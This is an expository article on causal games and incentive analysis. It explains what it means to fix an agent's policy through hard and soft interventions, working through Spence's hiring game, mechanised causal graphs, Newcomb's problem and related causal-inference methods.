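# Hard interventions that fix an agent's policy in causal models of incentives

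## Causal games and the hiring example

Fixing an agent's policy means setting its decision rule from outside, so that the agent no longer chooses it. People do this to stop an agent from responding to something it ought to ignore, or to work out how everyone else would behave once that agent's policy is fixed. The idea belongs to the theory of causal games, which are diagrams of which variables influence which when several agents each pursue their own interests, together with the probabilities and payoffs needed to calculate what the agents will do. The background comes partly from statistics (what it means to intervene on a system instead of watching it) and partly from game theory (what it means to choose well against others who are also choosing well). One small example, about a worker who wants a job and a firm that would rather hire hard workers, is enough to explain both.

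### Observing and intervening

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never run in a circle. Take three variables in a line:

Temperament → University → Job

A worker is either hard-working or lazy, goes to university or doesn't, and gets a job offer or doesn't. Suppose for the moment that the following are plain statistical facts about some town. Half of the workers are hard-working. Half of the hard-working ones go to university, and none of the lazy ones do. The local firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of everybody else. Each variable then has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables pointing at it, which are its parents, and multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any combination:

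P(temperament, university, job) = P(temperament) × P(university | temperament) × P(job | university)

Every graduate in this town is a hard worker. Now suppose the council sends every young person to university. Half of the graduates are then lazy, so nobody can infer a worker's temperament from a degree. The worker has a degree in both cases, but in the second it results from the council's policy.

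The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the notation for what the council did. To write do(X = x) is to set X to the value x, erase the arrows that point into X, and leave every other distribution as it was. In the formula above the factor P(university | temperament) simply drops out:

P(temperament, job | do(University = yes)) = P(temperament) × P(job | University = yes)

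In the hiring example, P(hard-working | University = yes) is 1, while P(hard-working | do(University = yes)) is 1/2. Evidence travels both along and against the arrows, but the effects of an intervention travel only along them. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, distinguish causal models from associative ones by their concern with intervention and not just observation.

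*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls do(X = x), which forces X to take the value x, a hard intervention. A soft intervention gives X a new distribution, possibly with different parents. For example, a grant that brought a quarter of the lazy workers to university would be a soft intervention on University. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new distribution gives one value probability 1.

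### The hiring game

Leaving every other distribution unchanged is harmless when the system consists of rainfall and wet pavements, but less clearly so in the hiring example. Under the formula, the firm still hires every graduate after the council's decree, even though a degree no longer identifies hard workers. A firm that cares about its money would probably notice this and change its hiring policy. A causal game allows for this by treating the worker's study policy and the firm's hiring policy as choices.

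A causal game has chance variables such as Temperament, whose probabilities are given, as well as decision variables and utility variables. Each decision variable belongs to an agent and has no probability distribution until that agent chooses one. The arrows into it come from the variables the agent can observe when deciding. The utility variables are the agents' payoffs. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) similarly describes the closely related structural causal game as a causal model in which some variables are decisions and utilities belonging to particular agents.

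Hammond and colleagues use a hiring game as their running example. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) credit this game to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job market signalling. The worker knows their own temperament when deciding whether to go to university. The firm uses an automated system that checks only whether the applicant has a degree. The graph therefore has arrows from Temperament to University and from University to Job, but none from Temperament to Job. All three variables have arrows to the worker's payoff, but only Temperament and Job have arrows to the firm's payoff.

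A job is worth 5 to the worker. The other numbers depend on temperament:

| Temperament | Probability | Worker's cost of university | Firm's payoff if it hires | Firm's payoff if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Lazy | 1/2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The −1 is an opportunity cost, for turning away someone the firm would have wanted.

A decision rule gives the probability of each action at one decision, for every observation the agent may have. The worker's rule is therefore two numbers, the probability of going to university if hard-working and the probability of going if lazy. The firm's is also two numbers, the probability of hiring someone with a degree and the probability of hiring someone without one. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. Each agent here makes only one decision, so its policy is a single decision rule.

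A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected utility, given the policies of the others. In this game, both agents' best responses reduce to thresholds. Let q be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given what the firm's system sees. Hiring yields 3q − 2(1 − q), which is 5q − 2, and rejecting yields −q. The firm therefore does better by hiring when q is above 1/3 and by rejecting when q is below 1/3, and does equally well either way at 1/3. The worker's choice depends on how much a degree raises the chance of a job. If graduates get a job with probability x and others with probability y, university brings an expected gain of 5(x − y), minus 1 for a hard worker or 2 for a lazy one. A hard worker therefore does better by going if x − y is more than 1/5, and a lazy one only if it is more than 2/5.

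A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the others. Hammond and colleagues list three families of them for this game (the names are added here for convenience):

| Equilibrium | Worker | Firm, if it sees a degree | Firm, if it sees none | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-university | Never goes | Hires with any probability | Always hires | 5 |
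| Mixed | Goes with probability 1/2 if hard-working, never if lazy | Always hires | Hires with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| All-university | Always goes | Always hires | Hires with any probability up to 3/5 | 7/2 |

The mixed equilibrium is the one in the town described earlier. In it, a degree raises a worker's chance of a job from 4/5 to 1. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 4/5 × 5 = 4 by staying away, so going half the time is as good as any other choice. A lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 by going and 4 by staying away, so stays away.

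Only hard workers have degrees, so the firm does best to hire every graduate. Hard workers without a degree make up a quarter of all workers, and lazy workers without one make up half, so the chance that an applicant without a degree is hard-working is (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3. This is the firm's threshold, so hiring and rejecting such an applicant both give it −1/3 on average, and hiring with probability 4/5 is as good as any other policy. Neither side can gain by changing its policy, and the worker gets 4 whatever their temperament.

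In this equilibrium, a hard worker gets a job with probability 9/10 and a lazy worker with probability 4/5, so the overall probability is 17/20. Mishra and colleagues give the worker's probability as 9/10, but that is correct only for hard workers.

With these payoffs, there is no equilibrium in which exactly the hard workers go to university and the degree sorts people perfectly. The firm would reject everyone without a degree, and a lazy worker would then gain 3 by getting one, because the job is worth 5 and studying lowers a lazy worker's payoff by only 2. The firm earns 1/2 on average in all three families of equilibria, the same as it would earn by ignoring degrees and hiring everybody, but the worker's average payoff differs. In the all-university equilibria, studying accounts for the whole drop from 5 to 7/2. In the mixed equilibrium, studying lowers the average payoff by only 1/4,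 and the other 3/4 of the drop from 5 to 4 comes from the jobs that some workers without degrees fail to get.

Observing a decision and intervening on it can also give different expected payoffs. Hammond and colleagues calculate the worker's expected payoff given that they went to university. Nobody goes in the no-university equilibria, so the observation rules those out and leaves two possible answers, 4 and 7/2, one for each of the other families of equilibria. If somebody instead sends the worker to university in the mixed equilibrium without the firm knowing, the firm still hires every graduate. But the worker is now as likely to be lazy as not, so university reduces their payoff by 3/2 on average, and the expected payoff is 7/2 instead of 4.

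Getting two answers to one question is normal in this framework, because the theory assumes that the players will reach some equilibrium but doesn't specify which. Hammond and colleagues therefore give the whole set of answers, or ask whether something holds in every equilibrium. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) instead adds a rule for selecting an equilibrium to the definition of the game, and solves the game again after each intervention. This requires one more assumption, which would be a large one in the hiring game, since the worker's payoff ranges from 7/2 to 5 depending on the equilibrium.

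Diagrams of this kind originally modelled a single decision-maker. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a text in print since at least 1984, wanted to describe decision problems in a way that people without mathematical training could follow. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended the diagrams to several agents, and published a journal article under the same title in 2003 (Koller and Milch, 2003). They focused mostly on computation. In one test, 34 landowners along a new road each decide what to build. The full game tree has 3⁶⁸ endpoints, but their algorithm found an equilibrium in under an hour and a half by breaking the game into small pieces. Their diagrams did not require the arrows between chance variables to be causal. Hammond and colleagues added this requirement in causal games, where the graph must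 be correct under every intervention do(X = x), whatever policies the agents choose.

### The mechanised graph

The arrow from University to Job means that the firm sees the degree. The firm's *rule* for treating degrees also depends on how workers behave in general, but nothing in the graph so far represents this influence. If lazy workers start going to university in large numbers, a sensible firm changes its rule before it looks at any particular applicant.

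The mechanised graph allows for this by giving each variable a second node, which represents the rule or distribution that governs it. In the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. One added node represents his watering policy, and another represents how the grass responds to water. If the grass is replaced with a variety that needs less water, Mr Jones will probably water less. An arrow from the grass's added node to his policy node represents this adaptation.

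The construction for the hiring game starts with the five variables of the ordinary graph: Temperament, University, Job and the two payoffs. It adds a node for the distribution of Temperament, a node for each payoff function, and a node for each decision rule (Π₁ for the worker and Π₂ for the firm), with an arrow from each added node to the variable it governs. Further arrows, called strategic dependences, run into each decision rule from every other added node on which that agent's best response can depend. No arrows go into the distribution of Temperament or the payoff functions, because nobody in the game chooses them.

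Philip Dawid had already drawn the graph with the added nodes in 2002, but he did not study how those nodes depend on one another. Hammond and colleagues added the arrows between them. Dawid still favours showing this sort of information in the graph. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), he surveys the many things people mean by the term and finds the version with explicit nodes for interventions the cleanest.

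The graph alone is enough to decide where the arrows go, so there is no need to try every possible set of payoffs and probabilities to see whether the best response ever changes. The test uses d-separation, a criterion for reading off a causal graph whether one variable can carry information about another. A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. Observing a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the flow of information through it. Temperament helps predict Job, for instance, but adds nothing once you know whether the worker went to university. The exception is a collider, a variable with two arrows of the path pointing into it, which blocks information until somebody observes it or something it influences. Two causes of the same event may be independent, but once you know that the event happened, learning about one tells you about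 the other. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent given what has been observed.

The test starts from the graph with the added nodes but with no arrows between them. It puts an arrow from a node into an agent's decision rule if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

- Once we know what the agent sees and what it does, is there still an open path from the node to the agent's own payoffs that its action can affect?
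- If we know nothing, is there an open path from the node to what the agent sees?

An open path runs from the firm's rule Π₂ through Job to the worker's payoff, and neither the worker's temperament nor the decision about university blocks it. So the graph has an arrow from Π₂ to the worker's rule, Π₁. This matches the arithmetic, since both kinds of worker should go to university if the firm hires only graduates, and neither should if it ignores degrees.

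The arrow in the other direction is less obvious. The worker's decision rule matters to the firm, even though the firm sees whether the worker went to university, because what a degree reveals about temperament depends on who tends to get degrees. Mishra and colleagues trace the path from Π₁ to University, back up to Temperament, and down to the firm's payoff. University is a collider on this path, since both Π₁ and Temperament point into it, and the path is open because the firm observes University. If every worker goes to university, a graduate is hard-working with probability 1/2 and the firm should hire. If all the lazy workers go but only a quarter of the hard-working ones do, the probability falls to 1/5, below the threshold of 1/3, and the firm should reject the graduate, even though its system observes the same thing in both cases.

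Koller and Milch made this point with a card game. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The other sees only whether the first player bet, then decides whether to bet too. The second player needs to know the first player's rule to infer anything about the card from that decision. The structure is the same as in the hiring game, with the card in place of temperament. (In their 2001 diagrams, the arrows run the other way, from the rule that depends to the rule it depends on.) In a contrasting example, Alice may poison her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks her view. Bob can't tell whether she did, but he can see whether the tree is sick. Once he knows that, knowing whether she poisoned it wouldn't help him predict whether it will die, so he doesn't need to know Alice's rule to decide whether to call a tree doctor.

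The question about what the agent sees is needed because a best response only has to be best on average, so it can include any plan for situations that never come up. If no worker goes to university, the firm's plan for graduates doesn't affect its average payoff, which is why that entry in the no-university row of the table can be anything. Once some workers do go, the plan starts to matter. A node that affects how often an agent sees something can therefore change which rules are best responses, even when it has no bearing on what the agent should do after seeing it.

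This explains the arrow from the distribution of Temperament into the worker's rule, which looks odd because workers know their own temperament and don't need to know how common it is. If every worker were hard-working, the rule's instruction for lazy workers would never be used, so any instruction would do. Koller and Milch's test omits the question about what the agent sees and does not produce this arrow. In effect, it assumes that agents choose sensibly even in situations that never arise. The arrow makes no difference for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, such as the 1/2 used here.

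Running the test on every pair gives the full set of strategic dependences:

| Source of the arrow | Into the worker's rule Π₁? | Into the firm's rule Π₂? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of Temperament | Yes, but only for extreme probabilities | Yes |
| Worker's payoff function | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoff function | No | Yes |
| The other agent's decision rule | Yes | Yes |

Despite the two "No" entries, the firm has reason to care what university costs the worker, since the cost affects who goes. But the cost affects the firm only through the worker's rule, so someone who already knows the rule learns nothing more from the cost.

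An absent arrow means that the best response does not depend directly on the source for any payoffs and probabilities, while a present arrow means only that it does for some. For example, if lazy employees were worth as much to the firm as hard-working ones, the firm would hire everybody no matter how workers behaved, but the graph would still have an arrow from Π₁ to Π₂. The graph can therefore rule an incentive out, but we need the actual payoffs and probabilities to find out how strong an incentive is, or whether it operates at all in a given case.

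All of this assumes that both agents know the true payoffs and probabilities. Hammond and colleagues state this assumption and set aside the complications of relaxing it. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that multi-agent influence diagrams cannot in general represent agents who disagree about what game they are in, or about what the others believe. The assumption that agents play best responses is easier to relax, and Hammond and colleagues allow for agents whose responses are only close to the best.

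The arrows between Π₁ and Π₂ form a loop, which the ordinary graph may not contain. Causal models usually assume that the mechanisms behind different variables are independent, so that one can change how the grass grows without changing how the rain falls. That assumption fails when agents adapt to one another. In the hiring game, one can't work out either the worker's rule or the firm's first, so one has to look for pairs of rules that fit each other. The three families of equilibria contain all such pairs.

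## What it means to fix a policy

### The definition

In the hiring game, each side chooses a policy that is a best response to the other's. Hammond and colleagues build this assumption into the mechanised graph by giving every decision rule a *rationality relation*. The relation for the worker's rule Π₁ takes the values of all the nodes with arrows into Π₁ and returns every rule the worker might then choose. It returns more than one rule when several are equally good. For example, if a degree raises the chance of a job by exactly 1/5, a hard worker may go to university with any probability.

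To fix the worker's policy at a rule π is to replace this relation with a constant. Whatever the payoffs, the probabilities and the firm's policy, the relation now returns π and nothing else. This is a hard intervention on the node Π₁, written do(Π₁ = π). It has the following effects:

- The arrows into Π₁ disappear, because nothing influences the choice of rule any more.
- The arrows out of Π₁ remain. One runs to University, since the rule still governs who goes. Another runs to the firm's rule Π₂, since the firm still has reason to care who gets a degree.
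- The other agents choose again, and play best responses to π and to one another.

In the hiring game, the possible outcomes are therefore all the pairs (π, π₂) in which π₂ is a best response to π. Each pair gives a probability distribution:

P(temperament, university, job) = P(temperament) × π(university | temperament) × π₂(job | university)

Nothing requires π to be a good rule for the worker, so the pair need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

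Fixing the policy of an agent with several decisions means fixing its rule for every decision. If an outsider fixes only one rule, the agent still chooses the others and can take the fixed one into account.

A fixed policy is different from a fixed action. Suppose a regulator sets the firm's policy to "hire graduates only". The firm's system still hires or rejects each applicant depending on whether they have a degree, so the arrow from University to Job remains. But the firm can no longer change its rule if lazy workers start getting degrees too. Some policies do prescribe the same action in every case, such as Mishra and colleagues' example of rejecting every candidate.

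The definition also leaves open what physically counts as setting Π, so anyone who writes do(Π = π) has to decide. The choice can affect which arrows leave Π. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers two players who run identical source code. If an outsider tampers with one player's compiled program, the other player's policy stays the same. If the outsider changes what the code compiles to wherever it runs, both policies change, and the graph needs an arrow from one policy to the other.

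### The university lottery

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the operation with a lottery for university places. The worker's rule becomes "attend with probability 1/2", regardless of temperament, and the firm learns this before choosing its hiring policy.

Half of all workers are hard-working, and half of each type now get a degree. The probability that a graduate is hard-working is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

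and the same calculation gives 1/2 for applicants without a degree. The degree carries no information about temperament. Hiring anybody earns the firm 5 × 1/2 − 2 = 1/2 on average and rejecting them earns it −1/2, so the firm hires everyone. This is its only best response, since it sees applicants of both kinds.

The worker always gets the job, which is worth 5, and goes to university half the time. The average cost of going is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2, so the worker's expected payoff is

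5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4

The three families of equilibria gave the worker 5, 4 and 7/2, so this value is new. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the worker loses 1/2 more from studying but gains 3/4 from the jobs that some workers without degrees used to miss.

A worker who was free to choose would not follow the lottery. The firm hires everybody, so a degree brings no advantage, and the worker's best response is to stay at home and collect the full 5.

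### Conditioning on a policy

The same example shows how fixing a policy differs from conditioning on it. Conditioning on a policy means supposing that we have observed the worker using it, and keeping only the equilibria in which the worker does so. No equilibrium contains the lottery rule, because the firm would respond by hiring everyone, and the worker would then do better by never going to university. Hammond and colleagues therefore get an empty set of answers when they condition on the lottery, and the single answer 17/4 when they intervene.

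The two operations can differ even when an equilibrium does contain the rule. In the mixed equilibrium, hard workers go to university half the time and lazy workers never go. Only one equilibrium contains this rule, so conditioning on it gives a payoff of 4. Now fix the worker's policy at the same rule. The firm still does equally well by hiring or rejecting applicants without a degree, so it may hire them with any probability y. A quarter of workers have degrees and always get jobs, at a cost of 1 each, which makes the worker's expected payoff

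5 × (1/4 + 3/4 × y) − 1/4 = 1 + 15y/4

This ranges from 1, if the firm hires only graduates, to 19/4, if it hires everyone. In the original game, y had to be 4/5 because any other value would have given hard workers a reason to change how often they go. A worker with a fixed policy can't respond, so y can vary. Fixing a policy at its equilibrium value can therefore lead to an outcome other than the equilibrium.

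### Fixing an action

The intervention do(University = yes) cuts every arrow into the decision University, including the one from the worker's rule, Π₁. The worker then goes to university in every situation, regardless of the rule. No intervention that fixes a single action can reproduce a rule such as "go only if hard-working", because that rule prescribes different actions for different temperaments.

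The two operations can have different effects even when there is only one decision, if something else depends on the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory. You stand before two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. In the mechanised graph, your decision rule has an arrow to your decision and another to the node that governs the prediction.

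If we condition on the action, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected winnings are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If we intervene on the action, we cut the link between the decision and the rule behind it, so the action is no longer evidence about the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the chance that the million is there. If we intervene on the rule, both arrows out of it remain, so the prediction changes along with the decision. The expected winnings are then $990,000 and $11,000 again, if the predictor's record holds for either rule.

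Conditioning on the action and fixing the rule give the same answer here, but they give different answers when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that you would take just that box on seeing it full. Once you see the million, your action is no further evidence about whether it is there, so conditioning favours taking both boxes. Fixing the rule favours taking one, because it compares whole rules before you see what the boxes contain, and a rule of taking one box makes the million likely to be there. MacDermott and colleagues use the three calculations to characterise evidential, causal and functional decision theory respectively.

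### Soft interventions on the decision

A soft intervention on University could give it the same distribution as the lottery. Each worker would attend with probability 1/2, exactly as when someone fixes Π₁. But Hammond and colleagues treat interventions on ordinary variables as taking place after the agents have chosen their policies, so the firm keeps the rule it already had. The worker's payoff then depends on which equilibrium the players had reached:

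| Equilibrium before the lottery | Chance of a job with a degree | Chance without one | Worker's payoff under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-university | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 7/4 to 17/4 |
| Mixed | 1 | 4/5 | 15/4 |
| All-university | 1 | Anything from 0 to 3/5 | 7/4 to 13/4 |

In the mixed equilibrium, for example, half the workers have a degree and are certain to get a job, while the other half get one with probability 4/5. The worker's expected payoff is 5 × 9/10 − 3/4 = 15/4. This is less than 17/4 because the firm still hires as though degrees were informative.

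Hammond and colleagues say that a soft intervention on a variable and a hard intervention on its mechanism are essentially equivalent when there is only one agent, if that agent has *sufficient recall*. They don't prove this, but it is easy to see for an agent with one decision. Suppose the worker's chances of getting a job are given rather than chosen by a firm. Fixing the worker's rule at the lottery then produces the same probabilities for every variable as giving University the lottery's distribution, because there is no other agent to adapt.

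When an agent makes several decisions, its rules may depend on one another, much as the worker's and the firm's do. Sufficient recall means that these dependences never form a loop. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always has sufficient recall. If you remember what you saw and did this morning, you don't need to know what rule you were following to decide well this evening. So if an outsider fixed your morning rule, you would have no reason to change what you would do in any situation you might face in the evening.

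However, your morning rule may well depend on your evening one. Suppose ingredients cost 1 and a home-cooked dinner is worth 3, so you plan to shop in the morning and cook in the evening, for a total of 2. If you know that someone has fixed your evening rule at never cooking, you don't shop, and you end up with 0. If instead a soft intervention on the evening decision stops you from cooking after you have settled on your policy, you still buy the ingredients and end up with −1. You have sufficient recall in both cases. The equivalence is safe when the intervention covers all of the agent's decisions, but it can fail when the agent still has an earlier choice to adjust.

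### Changing how an agent chooses

An outsider can also intervene on Π₁ without fixing it, by replacing the worker's rationality relation with one that isn't constant. Hammond and colleagues allow any such replacement, including one that changes the arrows into Π₁. The new relation might describe an agent that minimises its own expected utility.

For example, suppose the worker becomes a careerist who ignores the cost of studying. This worker always goes to university if the firm is more likely to hire graduates than other applicants, and otherwise never goes. The arrow from the worker's payoff function into Π₁ disappears, but the one from the firm's rule remains, so we still have to look for pairs of rules that fit each other. There are two families of them:

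- The worker always goes, and the firm hires every graduate but would hire other applicants with some probability below 1. The worker's payoff is 7/2.
- The worker never goes, and the firm hires everyone it sees. The worker's payoff is 5.

The mixed equilibrium is gone, because a careerist always makes the same choice whether hard-working or lazy. Changing how the worker chooses has changed the possible outcomes, but the worker still responds to the firm. If a law then made the firm hire everybody, the careerist would stop going to university, whereas a worker with the lottery rule would still attend half the time.

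### The four primitive interventions

Mishra and colleagues give a general account of interventions in causal games. They call the variables of the original graph *object-level* variables and the added nodes *mechanism* variables, and build every intervention from four primitive operations. The examples here are from the hiring game:

| Primitive intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Change how an object-level variable is determined | Send everyone to university, or offer a grant |
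| Change how a mechanism variable is determined | Fix the worker's policy at the lottery, or tax graduates |
| Add an object-level variable | Introduce an aptitude test that the firm can see |
| Remove an object-level variable | Close the university |

Interventions on both object-level variables and mechanism variables can be hard or soft. Fixing a policy is a hard intervention on a mechanism variable. After any change to the object-level variables, the analyst has to check again which strategic dependences remain, because the paths between the nodes may have changed.

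Their first theorem is that these primitives are *sound* and *complete*. They define an intervention as a mapping from one set of probability distributions (one distribution for each way the agents might rationally play) to another such set. Soundness means that every primitive is an intervention in this sense. They prove this from the definitions. Operations on object-level variables change the factors that make up each distribution, and operations on decision rules change which policies count as rational. Both kinds of operation produce another set of distributions of the right kind.

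Completeness means that some sequence of primitives can reproduce any intervention at all. The proof constructs one, given the original game and the game that the intervention should produce:

1. Add every variable of the new game, which multiplies the joint distribution by that variable's own distribution.
2. Remove every variable of the old game, which divides the old distributions out again.
3. Give each decision rule in the new game the rationality relation it should have.

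This method is crude because it rebuilds the whole game even if only one variable has changed. Mishra and colleagues note that shorter sequences exist when the two games overlap. Fixing the worker's policy, for instance, takes a single step. The theorem guarantees that the list of primitives is complete, but it doesn't help in choosing an intervention. The list could also be shorter, since changing how an object-level variable is determined amounts to removing the variable and adding it back with a new distribution. Mishra and colleagues list this change as a separate primitive only for convenience. The operation on mechanism variables is necessary, because the other three don't change how the agents choose.

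Each operation that fixes a policy has an inverse, which restores the original rationality relation and the arrows into the decision rule. The worker then goes back to choosing best responses. The order of operations matters. If one person fixes the worker's policy at the lottery and another then fixes it at never attending, the worker never attends.

### Policies in general causal inference

Statisticians and computer scientists also study interventions that impose a rule, mostly in settings where nobody else responds strategically. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) gives the basic formula. Suppose an outsider sets X by a rule g that depends on an observed variable Z. The effect on an outcome Y is

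P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(y | do(X = g(z)), z) × P(z)

In words, we work out the effect of the prescribed action for each value of Z, then average these effects, weighting each by how common that value is. If the rule is random, we also average over the actions, weighting each by the probability that the rule gives it.

We can try this on the lottery, starting from the town in the mixed equilibrium. A hard worker gets 4 with or without a degree, and a lazy worker gets 3 with a degree and 4 without. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4 under the lottery, so the average is 15/4. This matches the soft intervention on University, because the formula holds the firm's hiring probabilities fixed. To get 17/4, we first have to solve for the firm's policy again.

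*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) describes several kinds of intervention as replacing the mechanism behind a variable with a new function. A hard intervention uses a constant, a deterministic rule has inputs but no added randomness, and a stochastic policy can have both. In the graph, according to *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026), the intervention deletes the old arrows into the variable and adds arrows from the new inputs, provided this creates no loop. The lottery is therefore a stochastic policy for the variable University. It is also a hard intervention on the node Π₁, because it sets that node to a single value, which is a rule.

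Stochastic interventions are popular partly because they can stay close to what people already do. One kind multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen factor e^δ, so that a person with probability p of treatment now has probability

e^δ p ÷ (e^δ p + 1 − p)

Setting δ to 0 changes nothing, and as δ grows, the probability approaches 1 for anyone who already had some chance of treatment. If we double the odds of going to university in the mixed equilibrium, the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for hard workers but stays at 0 for lazy ones. Data from the town contain no lazy graduates, so we can't learn directly from them what would happen to one. We would need that information to estimate the effect of a hard intervention that sent everyone to university, but not to estimate the effect of changing the odds.

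*Interpolated Stochastic Interventions Based on Propensity Scores, Target Policies and Treatment-Specific Costs* (De Aguas, 2026) extends the method to several treatments with different costs. An analyst can specify a target, such as one treatment for 80% of people, another for 10% and none for the rest, and then move gradually from existing behaviour towards a blend of that behaviour and the target. The method assumes that the rest of the data-generating process stays the same, which would be a poor assumption about a firm that notices the change.

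*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) also uses stochastic interventions, in a setting with several agents. An agent follows an expert's policy with probability 1 − σ and acts at random with probability σ. Suppose the expert's rule is "go only if hard-working", σ is 1/2, and the random action is a fair coin toss. Then hard workers go with probability 3/4 and lazy ones with probability 1/4. The paper classes this mixture as a soft intervention because the action still depends on the agent's situation. If σ is 1, this dependence disappears, and the policy in the hiring example is the lottery again.

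All these methods assume that the variable to intervene on has already been chosen. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, make that choice part of the problem. A *mixed policy* specifies which variables to control and what each decision rule may observe, and leaves the other variables to their usual mechanisms. Lee and Bareinboim show by example that controlling more variables can make the outcome worse.

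There are two actions, X₁ and X₂, and an observed variable C, each equal to 0 or 1. C is 1 half the time. If nobody intervenes, X₁ equals C four times out of five. X₂ matches a hidden coin toss whenever X₁ equals C, and otherwise takes the opposite value. The reward is 1 if C is 1 or X₂ matches the coin, and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are as follows:

| Variables controlled | Best expected reward |
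|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 |
| Both X₁ and X₂ | 0.75 |
| Only X₁ | 1 |

An agent that sets X₂ can't see the coin, so it matches the coin only half the time. An agent that sets X₁ equal to C and leaves X₂ alone gets a match every time, because X₂'s usual mechanism responds to the coin. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) therefore treats learning whether and where to intervene as a separate task.

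## Who knows that a policy has been fixed

If someone fixes the worker's policy at the lottery, the worker gets 17/4. If someone gives University the same distribution after both players have settled on their policies, the worker may get as little as 7/4. The worker attends at the same rate in both cases, but in the second the firm chooses its hiring rule without knowing about the lottery.

### Pre-policy and post-policy interventions

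Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents learn of it before they choose their policies, and *post-policy* if it is made after they have chosen. The analyst changes the game and then solves it for a pre-policy intervention, but for a post-policy intervention solves the original game first and then changes it, keeping everyone's policy the same.

In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention acts on one of the added nodes, so its effects can reach the other agents' decision rules through the strategic dependences. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable, and no arrow runs from an ordinary variable to a decision rule.

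Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions by what the agents know when they decide, although the names suggest that the order of events matters. Suppose the council secretly sends every young person to university, and the firm adopts its hiring rule three years later. The decree is post-policy even though it came first, because the firm chose its rule without knowing about it. If the council instead announces a decree that will take effect in three years, and the firm adopts its rule today, the intervention is pre-policy because the firm already knows about it.

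An agent that can't adapt its policy may still act differently. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make this point with the example of Mr Jones and his lawn in another post from the series. If he waters whenever the forecast is dry and somebody tampers with the forecast, he waters on different days while following the same policy. Similarly, a firm that hasn't heard of the decree still sees that an applicant has a degree and applies its rule for graduates.

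### Forced attendance, secret and open

Hammond and colleagues work through the case in which somebody forces the worker to attend university and the firm doesn't know. Let x be the probability that the firm hires a graduate under the rule it has already adopted. Everyone now has a degree, and studying costs 3/2 on average, so the worker's expected payoff is

5x − 3/2

In the mixed and all-university equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, so x is 1 and the worker gets 7/2. In the no-university equilibria, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and forced attendance puts the firm's unused plan for graduates into effect. The worker gets −3/2 if the plan was to reject every graduate and 1 if it was to hire half of them. Hammond and colleagues report only the endpoints, −3/2 and 7/2, but every value in between is also possible.

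The low end of the range requires a firm that plans to reject graduates. This plan is odd because it makes sense only if fewer than a third of graduates are hard-working, even though university is harder on lazy workers than on hard-working ones. But a firm that has never met a graduate has no experience to correct the plan.

Now suppose the firm learns of the decree before choosing its rule. As under the lottery, it can infer nothing about temperament from a degree, so it hires everyone it sees and the worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. This is the only possible result, whichever equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Whether the worker knows of the decree in advance doesn't matter, because the worker has no other decision to make.

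Here the worker does at least as well when the firm knows, but that depends on the rule. Suppose the council runs a remedial scheme that sends all the lazy workers to university and none of the hard-working ones. A firm that knows this rejects every graduate and hires everyone else. The worker then gets a job half the time and pays 2 for university the other half, for an average of 5/2 − 1 = 3/2. If the firm doesn't know and is using its rule from the mixed equilibrium, it hires all the graduates and four-fifths of the others, and the worker gets 5 × 9/10 − 1 = 7/2. The following table includes the other equilibria as well:

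| Rule imposed on the worker | Worker's payoff if the firm doesn't know | Worker's payoff if the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| Go with probability 1/2 | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |
| Go only if lazy | 3/2 to 4 | 3/2 |

Under the first two rules, an informed firm hires everyone and the worker gets the best payoff in the range. Under the third, a degree identifies lazy workers, and the worker gets the worst payoff.

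Under the remedial scheme, the firm earns 1/10 on average if it doesn't know about the scheme and keeps its rule from the mixed equilibrium, and 3/2 if it knows. Knowing can't hurt the firm here, because the worker's policy is fixed, so nobody reacts to what the firm does, and the firm could always keep its old rule.

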